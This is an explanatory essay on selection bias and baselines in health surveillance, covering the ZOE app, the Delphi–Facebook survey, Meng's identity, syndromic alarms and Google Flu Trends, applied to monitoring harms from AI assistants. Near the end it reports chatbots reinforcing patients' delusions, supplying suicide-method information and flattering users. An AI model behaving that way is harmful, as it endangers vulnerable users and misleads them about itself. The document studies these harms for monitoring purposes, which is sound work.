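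ZOE had become doubtful as an early warning by the Omicron waves of 2021 and 2022. Mellor, Overton and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the leading indicators of hospital admissions from COVID-19*, found that online searches and contacts with the National Health Service's advice line usually rose 5 to 20 days before admissions did. ZOE's symptom counts had no consistent lead, ranging from a week ahead of admissions to a week behind, depending on the place and wave.

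### The false plateau of July 2021

On July 15, 2021, days before England lifted most of its remaining restrictions, ZOE's *New cases plateau ahead of Freedom Day* (2021) estimated 33,118 new symptomatic cases a day, almost the same as the previous week's 33,723. Cases had risen by 40% in vaccinated people but had apparently fallen by 22% in unvaccinated people. ZOE suggested that the wave among the unvaccinated had peaked.

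A week later ZOE changed its method, and the plateau disappeared. ZOE's *Hopes that wave of infections had peaked fade* (2021) gave new figures for both weeks.

| New symptomatic cases per day | As published July 15 | Same week, new method | Next week, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | 17,581 | 30,572 | 36,250 |
| Partly or fully vaccinated | 15,537 | 16,617 | 23,769 |
| Total | 33,118 | 47,189 | 60,019 |

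The new total for the week of the supposed plateau was 42% higher than the old one, and cases then rose by another 27% in a week.

ZOE had too few unvaccinated contributors because its users had taken up vaccination faster than the rest of the country. Since May, the company had calculated separate rates for vaccinated and unvaccinated people and weighted them to match the population. This corrected for the difference in uptake but made the total depend heavily on the small unvaccinated group. In mid-May, according to ZOE's *COVID cases up but milder infections in vaccinated and in the young* (2021), the survey had 78,263 unvaccinated contributors and 599,414 vaccinated ones, and the unvaccinated group kept shrinking.

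Those who remained also differed from other unvaccinated people. ZOE's contributors were older than the general population, whereas unvaccinated people in the UK were more likely to be young, and young people were catching the virus more often. Until July, ZOE weighted by vaccination status without also adjusting for age. An unvaccinated user in late middle age might therefore represent several unvaccinated 20-year-olds at much higher risk of infection.

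ZOE's *COVID estimates updated as more people are being vaccinated* (2021) lists three changes made at once, so the revision was not a clean test of this explanation. ZOE began to adjust for age as well as vaccination status. It began to accept results from lateral flow tests, the rapid tests that people took at home, instead of only laboratory PCR tests. It also loosened its definition of "newly sick" to include people who reported less often and children whose parents reported for them. The rapid tests and the looser definition helped raise the number of recent test results behind the estimate from 10,303 to 33,507. ZOE did not publish the effect of each change separately.

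ZOE's new method raised the estimate for the week of the plateau by 14,071 daily cases, of which 12,991 (92%) were among unvaccinated people. The estimate for vaccinated people rose by only 7%. The rapid tests and the looser definition applied to both groups, so if they had caused most of the increase, the estimate for vaccinated people should have risen much more. The unusual makeup of the unvaccinated group is therefore the more likely cause. This evidence would be weaker if a disproportionate share of the rapid tests came from unvaccinated users, which can't be determined from ZOE's posts.

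### Other revisions, and a random sample for comparison

July's was the third of four major revisions in 2021.

| Date | Reason for the revision | Daily cases before | Daily cases after |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | Side effects of vaccination resembled COVID-19 | about 14,000 | about 9,000 |
| May 12 | 89% of contributors had had a vaccine dose, against 67.3% of UK adults | 1,615 | 2,782 |
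| July 21 | Too few unvaccinated contributors, and unusual ones | 33,118 | 47,189 |
| October 7 | Unvaccinated contributors had nearly vanished from some age groups | trend largely unchanged | trend largely unchanged |

Because of the February error, ZOE's figures wrongly suggested that the rapid fall in infections had stopped. Vaccination can cause fever and aches, and ZOE had counted many people with these side effects as possible COVID-19 cases. The decline reappeared when the company stopped counting known side effects in the first three days after a vaccination, as ZOE's *How we calculate COVID-19 incidence has changed and rates have now reduced* (2021) explains. The case definition had worked in 2020, when hardly anyone was vaccinated, but failed once vaccination began to produce the same symptoms.

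By September, unvaccinated people made up 5.5% of ZOE's contributors and 27.1% of the population, so each would have had to count as about five people. *Future-proofing our COVID estimates* (2021) describes how ZOE instead estimated how much vaccination reduced the risk of infection and used that figure to infer the rate among unvaccinated people from the rate among vaccinated people. The resulting curve was smoother but relied partly on an assumption, and the method would have missed a surge that occurred only among unvaccinated people.

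The best available check on ZOE was the Office for National Statistics (ONS) infection survey, which tested a large random sample of the population. The survey agreed well with independent estimates from *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), which used hospital deaths to work out when people had caught fatal infections. The ONS estimates followed a similar curve, with slightly earlier peaks before each lockdown.

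The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service (SPS), summarizing the hotspot research, reported that in 2020 ZOE's estimates were about as sensitive to changes in infection as the ONS survey and another large survey, REACT-1. By July 2021, ZOE's estimates were no longer as sensitive. After the revision, ZOE reported that its figures were closer to both surveys and to confirmed cases, though it showed this only in a graph. The closer agreement is encouraging, but it is not fully independent evidence for the new method, because ZOE could see the other surveys' results when choosing it.

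The random survey could not simply replace the app. Mellor and colleagues found that the ONS figures correlated highly with hospital admissions but came out too late for day-to-day decisions and included too few tests in each local area. The Swedish researchers combined the two kinds of data sensibly, using a small national survey to set the level and the app to track daily changes.

### Collider bias

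An unrepresentative sample can also make two traits look related when they are unrelated in the population. This can happen when both traits make people more likely to join the study. Epidemiologists call this collider bias because the effects of the two traits "collide" in the decision to join.

Suppose heavy and light users of an AI assistant are equally likely to suffer some harm. Of the light users who haven't been harmed, 1% join a monitoring project. Heavy users are more interested, so 5% of them join, whether or not they have been harmed. Light users who have been harmed also join at a rate of 5%.

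| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmed | 10,000 (10%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Unharmed people who join | 900 | 4,500 |
| Harmed people who join | 500 | 500 |
| Harm rate among volunteers | 36% | 10% |

Heavy use now appears to protect people only because light users seldom join unless something has gone wrong. A larger monitor would show the same false relationship with a smaller margin of error, and weighting volunteers by how much they use the assistant would not change the 36% or the 10%.

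The direction of the error depends on how the two reasons for joining combine. If 25% of harmed heavy users joined, each reason would multiply the chance of joining by five regardless of the other. The harm rate would then be 36% in both groups of volunteers, and the false relationship would disappear. If 50% of them joined, heavy use would look dangerous. Organizers would rarely know which case applied.

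Something similar may have happened in the ZOE app. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) discusses an analysis of users who took ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug. These users were twice as likely as others to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19, even after adjustment for age, weight, sex, diabetes and heart disease. In an earlier, smaller dataset from the app, their odds of reporting such symptoms were more than four times those of other users. But among users who had taken a test, the drugs appeared mildly protective.

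Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that each analysis included a different selection of people. People who take ACE inhibitors often have conditions that put them at higher risk from COVID-19, so they may have been keener to use the app, and people with symptoms may have been more likely to remember to report. The researchers who analyzed the app's data had already calculated that this kind of selection was enough to produce the whole relationship. Their calculation needs no outside data. It shows how strongly taking the drugs and having symptoms would have to affect joining for the result to be false, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

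### The Facebook survey's 17-point error

Unlike the ZOE app, the COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey, usually known as the Delphi–Facebook survey, recruited people through Facebook. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran the US version with Facebook, which drew a new random sample of its active adult users every day and showed them an invitation at the top of their feeds. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023) gives the survey's dates as April 6, 2020, to June 25, 2022. Most people ignored the invitation, so those who replied were not a random sample.

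From early 2021, the survey asked whether respondents had received a COVID-19 vaccine. CDC was counting the doses, so uptake was already known fairly accurately. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared CDC's count with three surveys.

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
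| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

With 250,000 responses, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the Facebook estimate was wrong by roughly 80 times that margin. The small Axios–Ipsos panel had much wider confidence intervals, which contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Education explains part of the error. In late March, people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of the Facebook survey's weighted respondents but 39% of American adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The survey's organizers weighted by age, gender and state but not by education or race. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by both, yet its estimate was still 14 points too high, so the people who replied must have differed from those who did not in other ways too. Bradley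 and colleagues suggest politics and rural residence.

Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos built its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and it supplied tablets and internet access to people who had neither. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the panel using only age and gender, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period.

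Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, two of which missed the CDC's figure. In India, a telephone survey with a median of 2,700 respondents overestimated vaccination by a median of 16 points. The Indian version of the Facebook survey had about 25,000 respondents and a much larger error of 39 points, according to Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*.

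### Meng's identity and the effective sample size

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that shows how a large sample can be so wrong:

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

The error is the sample's average minus the population's average. The last term, σ, is the trait's standard deviation in the population, a measure of how much people differ. For a yes-or-no trait with true rate p, it equals √(p(1−p)), which is largest when half the population has the trait. The fraction f is the share of the population in the sample, so the middle term shrinks as the sample approaches the whole population.

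The remaining term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between having the trait and being in the sample. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that ρ is zero on average for a truly random sample, because the trait does not affect who is included. If vaccinated people are more willing to answer, ρ is positive and the survey overestimates vaccination.

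The formula holds for any sample as a matter of arithmetic. Let R equal 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance of R and the trait, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, here ρ × √(f(1−f)) × σ, and dividing this by f gives Meng's formula.

The Facebook survey had 250,000 responses from a population of about 255 million adults, so √((1−f)/f) is about 32. With σ close to 0.49, a ρ of only about 0.011 is enough to produce an error of 17 points. A correlation that small would go undetected in most research, but the formula multiplies it by 32.

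The same formula gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be about as accurate. A random sample of m people has an average squared error of σ²/m if m is a tiny part of the population. The squared error of the actual sample is ρ² × ((1−f)/f) × σ². Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective sample size = (f/(1−f)) × (1/ρ²)

For the Facebook survey in May, this comes to about 8 people. Bradley and colleagues, who also accounted for the survey's weights, put the April figure below 10. *Six Statistical Senses* gives an example from the 2016 US presidential election, when ρ for Trump voters was about −0.005. At that value, answers from 2.3 million potential voters were no more accurate than those of about 400 people chosen at random.

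Collecting more responses of the same kind makes the stated margin of error more misleading. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that in a close election, with ρ and f held constant, the number of standard errors between the estimate and the truth grows with the square root of the sample size. Four times as many responses would halve the stated margin of error but leave the actual error unchanged. Meng named this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

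### A monitor with 50,000 volunteers

Suppose an AI assistant has 900 million users, 1% of whom have suffered a particular harm. Suppose also that 50,000 users join an opt-in monitor, that they all report accurately, and that ρ is 0.001, about a tenth of its value in the Facebook survey.

The sample is one user in 18,000, so √((1−f)/f) is about 134. The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995. The error is 0.001 × 134 × 0.0995 = 0.013, so the monitor's estimate of the harm rate would be about 2.3% instead of 1%. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from 2.2% to 2.5%, which excludes the true rate. The effective sample size is 56 people, and a random sample that small would usually contain one harmed person or none.

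A modest difference in joining rates is enough to produce such an error. About 1,170 of the 9 million harmed users would have joined, or 130 per million, compared with about 48,830 of the 891 million others, or 55 per million. Harmed users would therefore be about 2.4 times as likely to join. In the Swedish influenza cohort, uptake differed nearly sevenfold by education, so a ratio of 2.4 would not be surprising. Harmed users could also be less likely to join, for instance because they do not recognize the harm or are too attached to the assistant to report on it, and the monitor would then underestimate the harm.

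Recruiting another 50,000 people in the same way would not make the estimate more accurate. If harmed people remained 2.4 times as likely to join, the estimate would stay at 2.3%, ρ would rise to 0.0014, and the effective sample size would still be 56. The organizers also could not calculate ρ and correct for it, because that requires knowing the true rate. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it only because the CDC had counted the vaccinations.

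### When a trend survives the bias

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the criticism in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They argued that Bradley and colleagues had judged the survey by the wrong standard, because it was built to detect sudden changes and to compare places. A survey can do both even if its estimates of the level are wrong, as long as the bias stays about the same across times and places. They needed a large sample to follow individual cities and counties, and never expected its size to remove bias. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge this purpose but point out that the Delphi Group also published estimates of the level of vaccination.

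Reinhart and Tibshirani also object to treating ρ as a measure of data quality. When researchers calculate it from a survey's total error, it includes error from wrong answers as well as from biased participation. The Facebook survey asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated, while Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been and listed themselves as one of the possible answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that the second wording made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Bradley and colleagues accept that ρ can include such errors but argue that their effective sample sizes remain valid. For AI assistants, where people may disagree about what counts as harm, wrong answers could be as serious a problem as biased participation.

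The main dispute was about change over time. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error had grown from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey overstated how fast vaccination was rising as well as its level. Reinhart and Tibshirani answered that the error can grow even when nobody's willingness to respond changes. They imagined a population of two equal groups. One group is twice as likely to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey, so it makes up 80% of respondents.

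If 20% of the keener group and 10% of the other are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. Later, when the figures are 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error has grown from 3 points to 12, but the estimate is 1.2 times the true rate both times. In this example, a stable bias exaggerates the rise in percentage points (54 instead of 45) but doesn't affect the relative rise, since the true rate and the estimate both quadruple.

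For the first few months, the Facebook survey's estimates of vaccination rose roughly in proportion to CDC's within each state, though the proportions differed between states. The gap between the survey and CDC began to narrow in April and May, perhaps because the kinds of people who responded had changed or because CDC's state figures began to include vaccinated children.

Yang and colleagues tested the designers' argument directly. From February to mid-May 2021, the US survey's effective sample size was about 15 for the level of vaccination but about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next. The typical error in the weekly change was 0.7 points. This is a strong result for short intervals, but fourteen weekly errors of that size in the same direction add up to about 10 points. With independent random samples, an overestimate in one week would lower the next week's measured change,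 so the errors would not accumulate. A biased survey that measures weekly change well can therefore still give a poor estimate of the change over several months.

The survey's comparisons between groups were also more accurate than its estimates of levels. The rank correlation between its ordering of states by vaccination and the CDC's was only 0.31 in March 2021, according to Bradley and colleagues, but had risen to 0.78 by May. Reinhart and Tibshirani attribute the low correlation in March to the small differences between states at the time, and calculate that even a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. Yang and colleagues found that the survey correctly showed women ahead of men in vaccination but underestimated the gap, typically by 3 points.

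The bias in ZOE's estimates changed over time. Compared with ZOE's own revised figures, the original estimate was 56% too high in February 2021, 42% too low in May and 30% too low in July, so no constant correction could have fixed all three. In February and July, the error also hid whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking.

The same could happen to the monitor with 50,000 volunteers.

| | True harm rate | How much likelier harmed people are to join | Monitor's estimate |
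|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1% | 2.4 times | 2.3% |
| Harm doubles | 2% | 2.4 times | 4.6% |
| Harmed people become twice as keen to join | 1% | 4.7 times | 4.6% |
| Harm doubles and they become half as keen | 2% | 1.2 times | 2.4% |

If willingness to join stays constant, the monitor detects the doubling almost perfectly, even though its estimate of the level is wrong. But a change in willingness to join distorts the estimate, just as a change in willingness to report distorts a count of complaints. Healthy reports provide a denominator but don't remove this distortion, because the people who send them also chose to join.

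Following only people who joined before a change would remove the effect of new recruits. It would not have solved ZOE's problem, which arose because existing contributors left the unvaccinated group. Users of an AI assistant can also move between groups. If those who dislike a new model switch to a competitor, the remaining volunteers will be those who like it, and their reports may become more favorable even if the model is worse than the old one.

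## Emergency-department monitoring and Google Flu Trends: estimating what is normal

Health agencies have used records of emergency-department visits and online searches to watch for outbreaks. Because nobody has to join a study, these records avoid much of the recruitment bias of volunteer systems. But most of the visits and searches come from ordinary illness, so an agency can recognize an outbreak only if it has a good estimate of how many visits or searches there would have been without it.

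### From a visit to an alarm

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse or clerk types a few words about the reason for the visit. Software searches these notes for keywords and common misspellings and assigns each visit to a syndrome, such as respiratory illness, fever, diarrhea or vomiting. The health department counts the visits for each syndrome every day. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) report in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that New York City's system covered 88% of the city's emergency visits in 2003–04 and more than 95% from 2008, with a delay of about one day. Over ten influenza seasons, about 2% of the 38 million visits it recorded were for influenza-like illness.

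The expected number of visits depends on the day of the week and the season. Suppose a city averages 200 respiratory visits a day, and in past records visits were 25% above the yearly average in January and 20% above the weekly average on Mondays. The expected count for a Monday in January is then 200 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 300. If Sundays are 12% below the weekly average, the expected count for a Sunday in January is 220. A count of 270 would be low for that Monday and high for that Sunday.

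One widely used alarm method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over several days. It first turns each day's count into a score:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The method then updates a running total, S:

S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + z − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 each day keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and the total, S, can never fall below zero, so a quiet month does not delay the next alarm. Here an alarm is raised when S exceeds 4. The table covers a week in January, with a standard deviation of 10% of the expected count.

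| | Expected | Observed | Score (z) | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 300 | 336 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tuesday | 270 | 308 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Wednesday | 250 | 290 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Thursday | 250 | 280 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Friday | 240 | 276 | 1.5 | 4.4 (alarm) |

Visits fell throughout the week, but the alarm sounded on Friday because each day's count was moderately above normal for that day. A rule that checked each day separately and required a count two standard deviations above normal would have missed the excess. If the daily scores are independent and normally distributed, these settings produce a false alarm about once every 336 days. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 reduces this to about once every 930 days but delays real alarms.

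Olson and colleagues used an older method, Serfling regression, which fits a smooth yearly curve to weeks without an epidemic. They set a threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the curve and dated the start of an epidemic to the first of several consecutive weeks above that threshold. About 2.5% of normal weeks would exceed it by chance, so requiring consecutive weeks removes many false alarms but adds some delay.

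Both methods need a baseline that contains no outbreak. Some systems instead compare each week with the few weeks before it, which helps when there is no long history but can hide slow changes. If a harm grows by 2% a week and the baseline is the average of the previous four weeks, each new week is only about 5% above the baseline, even though the harm nearly triples in a year. This kind of alarm might never detect a gradual increase in dependence on an AI assistant.

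### Watching fifty categories at once

Health departments run many alarms at the same time, and a monitor of AI assistants would too. If it checked 50 categories of harm every week, each with a 1% weekly chance of a false alarm, it would average 50 × 52 × 0.01 = 26 false alarms in a year when nothing unusual happened. If the categories were independent, at least one would give a false alarm in about 39% of weeks.

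The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each category then has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm per week, and the expected total across all categories drops to about one every two years. However, a category must rise 3.5 standard deviations above normal, instead of 2.3, to trigger an alarm.

Suppose four real problems occur in a year, each of which raises its category by three standard deviations for one week.

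| | 1% per category | 0.02% per category |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | 26 | 0.5 |
| Real problems detected, out of four | 3 | 1.2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 10% | 69% |
| Share that are real if only one problem occurs | 3% | 36% |

In the last row, the alarms are just as sensitive as before, but their positive predictive value is lower because there are fewer real problems to find. The strict alarm would have many more chances to detect a problem that lasted for months, so strictness makes brief harms harder to detect than lasting ones.

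The predictive value of a case definition changes in the same way. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* cites studies in which 20% to 70% of people tested because of influenza-like illness during the influenza season had influenza. The same rise in influenza-like illness can therefore reflect different amounts of influenza in different weeks.

### What the systems built after 2001 found

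New York's system began in November 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, when many US health departments wanted early warning of bioterrorism. In *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (2004), Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues reviewed its first year, which covered 2.5 million visits. They found that 95% of the fever alarms and 64% of the respiratory alarms came during peak influenza activity. More than 80% of the alarms for diarrhea and vomiting came when norovirus or rotavirus was probably circulating. So the alarms mostly detected real illness, but it was illness that returns every year.

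The system did less well with small outbreaks. Balter, Weiss and colleagues (2005) reviewed three years of the city's alarms for stomach illness and found that the alarms picked up citywide waves but not the local outbreaks that the health department learned about in other ways. Many people with food poisoning never go to an emergency department, and those who do may go to different ones.

No bioterrorist attack has tested these systems, so researchers have had to simulate outbreaks. In *Syndromic Surveillance: Is It Worth the Effort?* (2004), Stoto, Schonlau and Mariano added 18 imaginary patients to one hospital's real counts of influenza-like illness. In a fast outbreak, with nine of these patients arriving in the first two days, the chance of an alarm by the second day was only about 50%. When the 18 patients arrived over nine days, the chance of an alarm by the ninth day was no higher.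 By then, a doctor might well have diagnosed one of them. These results make it hard to justify the cost of such a system as protection against an attack alone, especially since someone has to investigate every false alarm. The system is easier to justify if it also does everyday work such as tracking influenza.

Emergency-department monitoring detected the 2009 influenza pandemic promptly. In New York, influenza-like illness crossed the threshold in late April, the same week as in CDC's national data, and peaked at 14.3% of emergency visits. Frightened people with mild symptoms probably made some of those visits. The city's autumn peak was only 4.5%, although nationally the autumn wave was much larger than the spring one.

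### Bug Watch and the demand for COVID-19 tests

In 2020, the UK offered a COVID-19 test to anyone with a new continuous cough, a high temperature or a loss of smell or taste. To predict how many tests it would need, the government had to know how many people would have had a cough or fever even without COVID-19. It could not get this number from medical records because most people with a cough do not see a doctor.

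A volunteer cohort called Bug Watch had measured how often people normally develop a cough or fever. Its researchers invited 19,741 adults from an earlier national health survey to keep a daily symptom diary for six months in 2018–19. In *Impact of baseline cases of cough and fever*, Eyre, Burns and colleagues (2021) analyzed 873 participants who completed at least 75% of the surveys. After weighting by age, sex and region, they estimated that new episodes of cough or fever ranged from 1,333 per 100,000 people a week in June to 4,958 in December.

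At the December rate, the whole UK would have had about 445,000 new cases a day without any COVID-19. If 80% of those people had asked for a test, they would have needed about 356,000 tests a day, but laboratories could process only about 208,000. Even in the worst of four COVID-19 scenarios, with 72,536 infections a day in January, only 14.9% of the tests would have gone to people who had the disease.

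Early results from another cohort, Virus Watch, suggested that cough and fever from other causes had fallen by a median of 73% between July and November 2020, probably because people were avoiding one another. The baseline had been carefully measured two years earlier, but it was now almost four times too high. With the 73% reduction and the same number of COVID-19 cases, predicted demand in January fell from about 341,000 tests a day to 129,000, and the share of tests for people with COVID-19 rose to 39%.

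Bug Watch participants were also older and healthier than the general population. Eyre and colleagues adjusted for age but not for health, so the original estimates may have been somewhat low. This is a modest problem compared with having no estimate. People felt lonely and quarreled with their partners long before chatbots existed, so anyone monitoring AI assistants by asking users about such experiences would need to know how common they are among similar people who seldom use an assistant.

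### How Google Flu Trends worked

In November 2008, Google began to estimate influenza activity from searches. Its engineers had counted how often people in each US state typed each of the 50 million most common queries every week from 2003. They compared each query's history with CDC's figures for the share of doctor visits due to influenza-like illness, and kept the 45 queries that together matched best. The model then used one number, the share of all searches that matched these queries, to estimate the share of visits:

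log-odds of an influenza-like visit = a + b × log-odds of an influenza-related search

The log-odds of a share p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Using log-odds keeps the estimated share between 0 and 100%. The engineers chose a and b to fit the past data.

At first the estimates closely tracked CDC's figures. In the 2007–08 season, which Google had not used to fit the model, the average correlation between the two across nine regions was 0.97. Google's estimates were available about a day after each week ended, while CDC's figures took one to two weeks.

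Google Flu Trends first failed in spring 2009, at the start of the influenza pandemic. According to Olson and colleagues, influenza-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits nationally, but Google Flu Trends estimated 1.5%. In New York City, it peaked at 14.3% of emergency-department visits, while Google's estimate for the state was 1.4%. The model detected about 3% of the national rise in illness above the usual baseline.

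*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) examined this error. The researchers worked at Google and CDC and could see the searches themselves. Nearly half of the original model's search volume concerned complications of influenza, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than expected during the pandemic. Only 8% concerned the symptoms of influenza itself, though searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow CDC's figures closely. The model was based on how people searched during ordinary winters, and they searched differently during the spring pandemic.

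Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries, mostly about symptoms. For the spring wave, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with CDC's data, compared with 0.29 for the original. But Google had fitted the new model to those same months, so the higher correlation is weak evidence that it could predict flu activity. Cook and colleagues also left out two weeks of intense news coverage at the start of the pandemic, when public health officials would most have wanted a reliable estimate.

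### The overestimates and their causes

The new model failed in the opposite direction. In the 2012–13 season, it estimated the national peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with CDC's 6.1%. Its estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before CDC's data did and peaked three weeks after CDC's data.

| | CDC or city data | Google Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|
| National peak, spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
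| New York City peak, spring 2009 | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| National peak, 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| New York City peak, 2012–13 | 5.9% | 12.7% |

High correlations with CDC's data hid both failures. Over the whole pandemic, from March to December 2009, the original model's correlation was still 0.91, because the large autumn wave outweighed the spring one. In 2012–13, Google's estimates explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in CDC's national figures but greatly exaggerated the epidemic.

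*Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, mentions two possible reasons for the overestimates. News coverage prompts healthy people to search, and influenza is hard to distinguish from illnesses with similar symptoms. The 2009 revision may have increased the effect of news coverage. In the revised model, 72% of the queries contained the word "flu", compared with 14% in the original, and people who have just watched a news report about flu seem more likely to search for "flu" than "bronchitis".

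In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues identify overfitting as another problem, in which a model learns coincidences in past data that don't continue. Google had compared 50 million queries with only 1,152 data points, so many queries were bound to match by chance or because they were also popular in winter. Its engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. Lazer and colleagues also point to changes in Google's search engine, which began suggesting related searches in 2011 and, in 2012, showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could increase influenza searches without any increase in influenza.

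"The Parable of Google Flu" found that Google Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. An error that consistent is easy to correct if someone keeps checking the estimates against official data. A simple forecast from CDC figures that were about two weeks old had roughly a third less error than Google Flu Trends. A model that combined the two had less than half the error of Google's estimates and about a quarter less than the forecast from CDC figures alone. The searches therefore contained useful information, but only as a supplement to the slower CDC data that Google had hoped to anticipate.

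According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google recalibrated its model again for 2013–14. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### Chatbots in psychiatric notes

Hospital records let researchers study chatbot use without recruiting anyone. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Danish researchers searched the notes of all patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found matches in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, for example by reinforcing delusions or supplying information about suicide methods. In 32 cases, patients seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for instance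 to relieve loneliness or learn about their illness.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee published a similar search in an October 2026 abstract, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Three raters separated 28 patients with "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use, from 17 who used AI neutrally. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and a keyword search alone would have counted all 73 patients.

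| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients receiving mental health care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Any possible harm from chatbot use | 38 (0.070%) | not counted |
| Delusions or psychosis linked to chatbot use | 11 (0.020%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The two rates are fairly close when the case definitions match, though the Danish rate looks five times as high when they don't. Both are probably too low because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots.

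Neither search has a useful baseline. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost nobody could have mentioned it to a psychiatrist, so the count had to rise from about zero whether or not chatbots did any harm. Aarhus University's *New research*, an article about the Danish study, reports a clear increase over time but attributes part of it to greater awareness among staff. A better baseline would be the number of people who developed psychosis each year before chatbots were common, which a search for the word "ChatGPT" cannot provide. Vaccine safety agencies make a similar comparison between reports and the background rates of medical events.

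*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that 24 of the 28 cases at Vanderbilt came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so a constant rate would have put roughly 16 cases there. The excess is unlikely to be chance, but many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had read about AI psychosis, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the cases and rarely seemed to have started new ones.

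Doctors' impressions of the trend conflict. Vanderbilt's clinicians began their search because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the Boston psychiatrist John Torous recalls expecting a wave of patients after reading the news, but none came. Both could be right, because Vanderbilt's 28 cases amount to about one every six weeks across a large medical center, and an individual psychiatrist could easily see none in a year. Researchers in London plan a third search, using records at South London and Maudsley, and will also examine which groups of patients use chatbots.

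### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT opened the day after ChatGPT's release. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from 89,346 users and tested whether an automatic alarm could have detected important changes as they happened. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each post by a few topics from a list it has learned. The system learned its first list from the forum's first 16 weeks and learned a new one whenever the old list no longer described new posts well, which happened three times.

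For each topic, the system tests whether posts about it have become more than 5% more common than they were before the test began. Because this baseline is fixed, a slow rise cannot become part of it. The test also handles repeated checking better than a weekly alarm with a 1% error rate. It works much like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets every day that the topic has grown by that much. The alarm sounds if the gambler reaches $10. If the topic has not grown by that much, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%, however long the gambler plays. To watch 50 topics with the same overall error rate, each topic's gambler would have to reach $500. If a topic is growing, the winnings compound, and Dai and colleagues found that watching more topics typically delayed alerts by only a few weeks.

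On October 29, 2024, the system raised an alert about the use of ChatGPT for therapy. Posts about this use had begun to increase more than five months earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The alert came about six months before the company withdrew an overly flattering update to the model.

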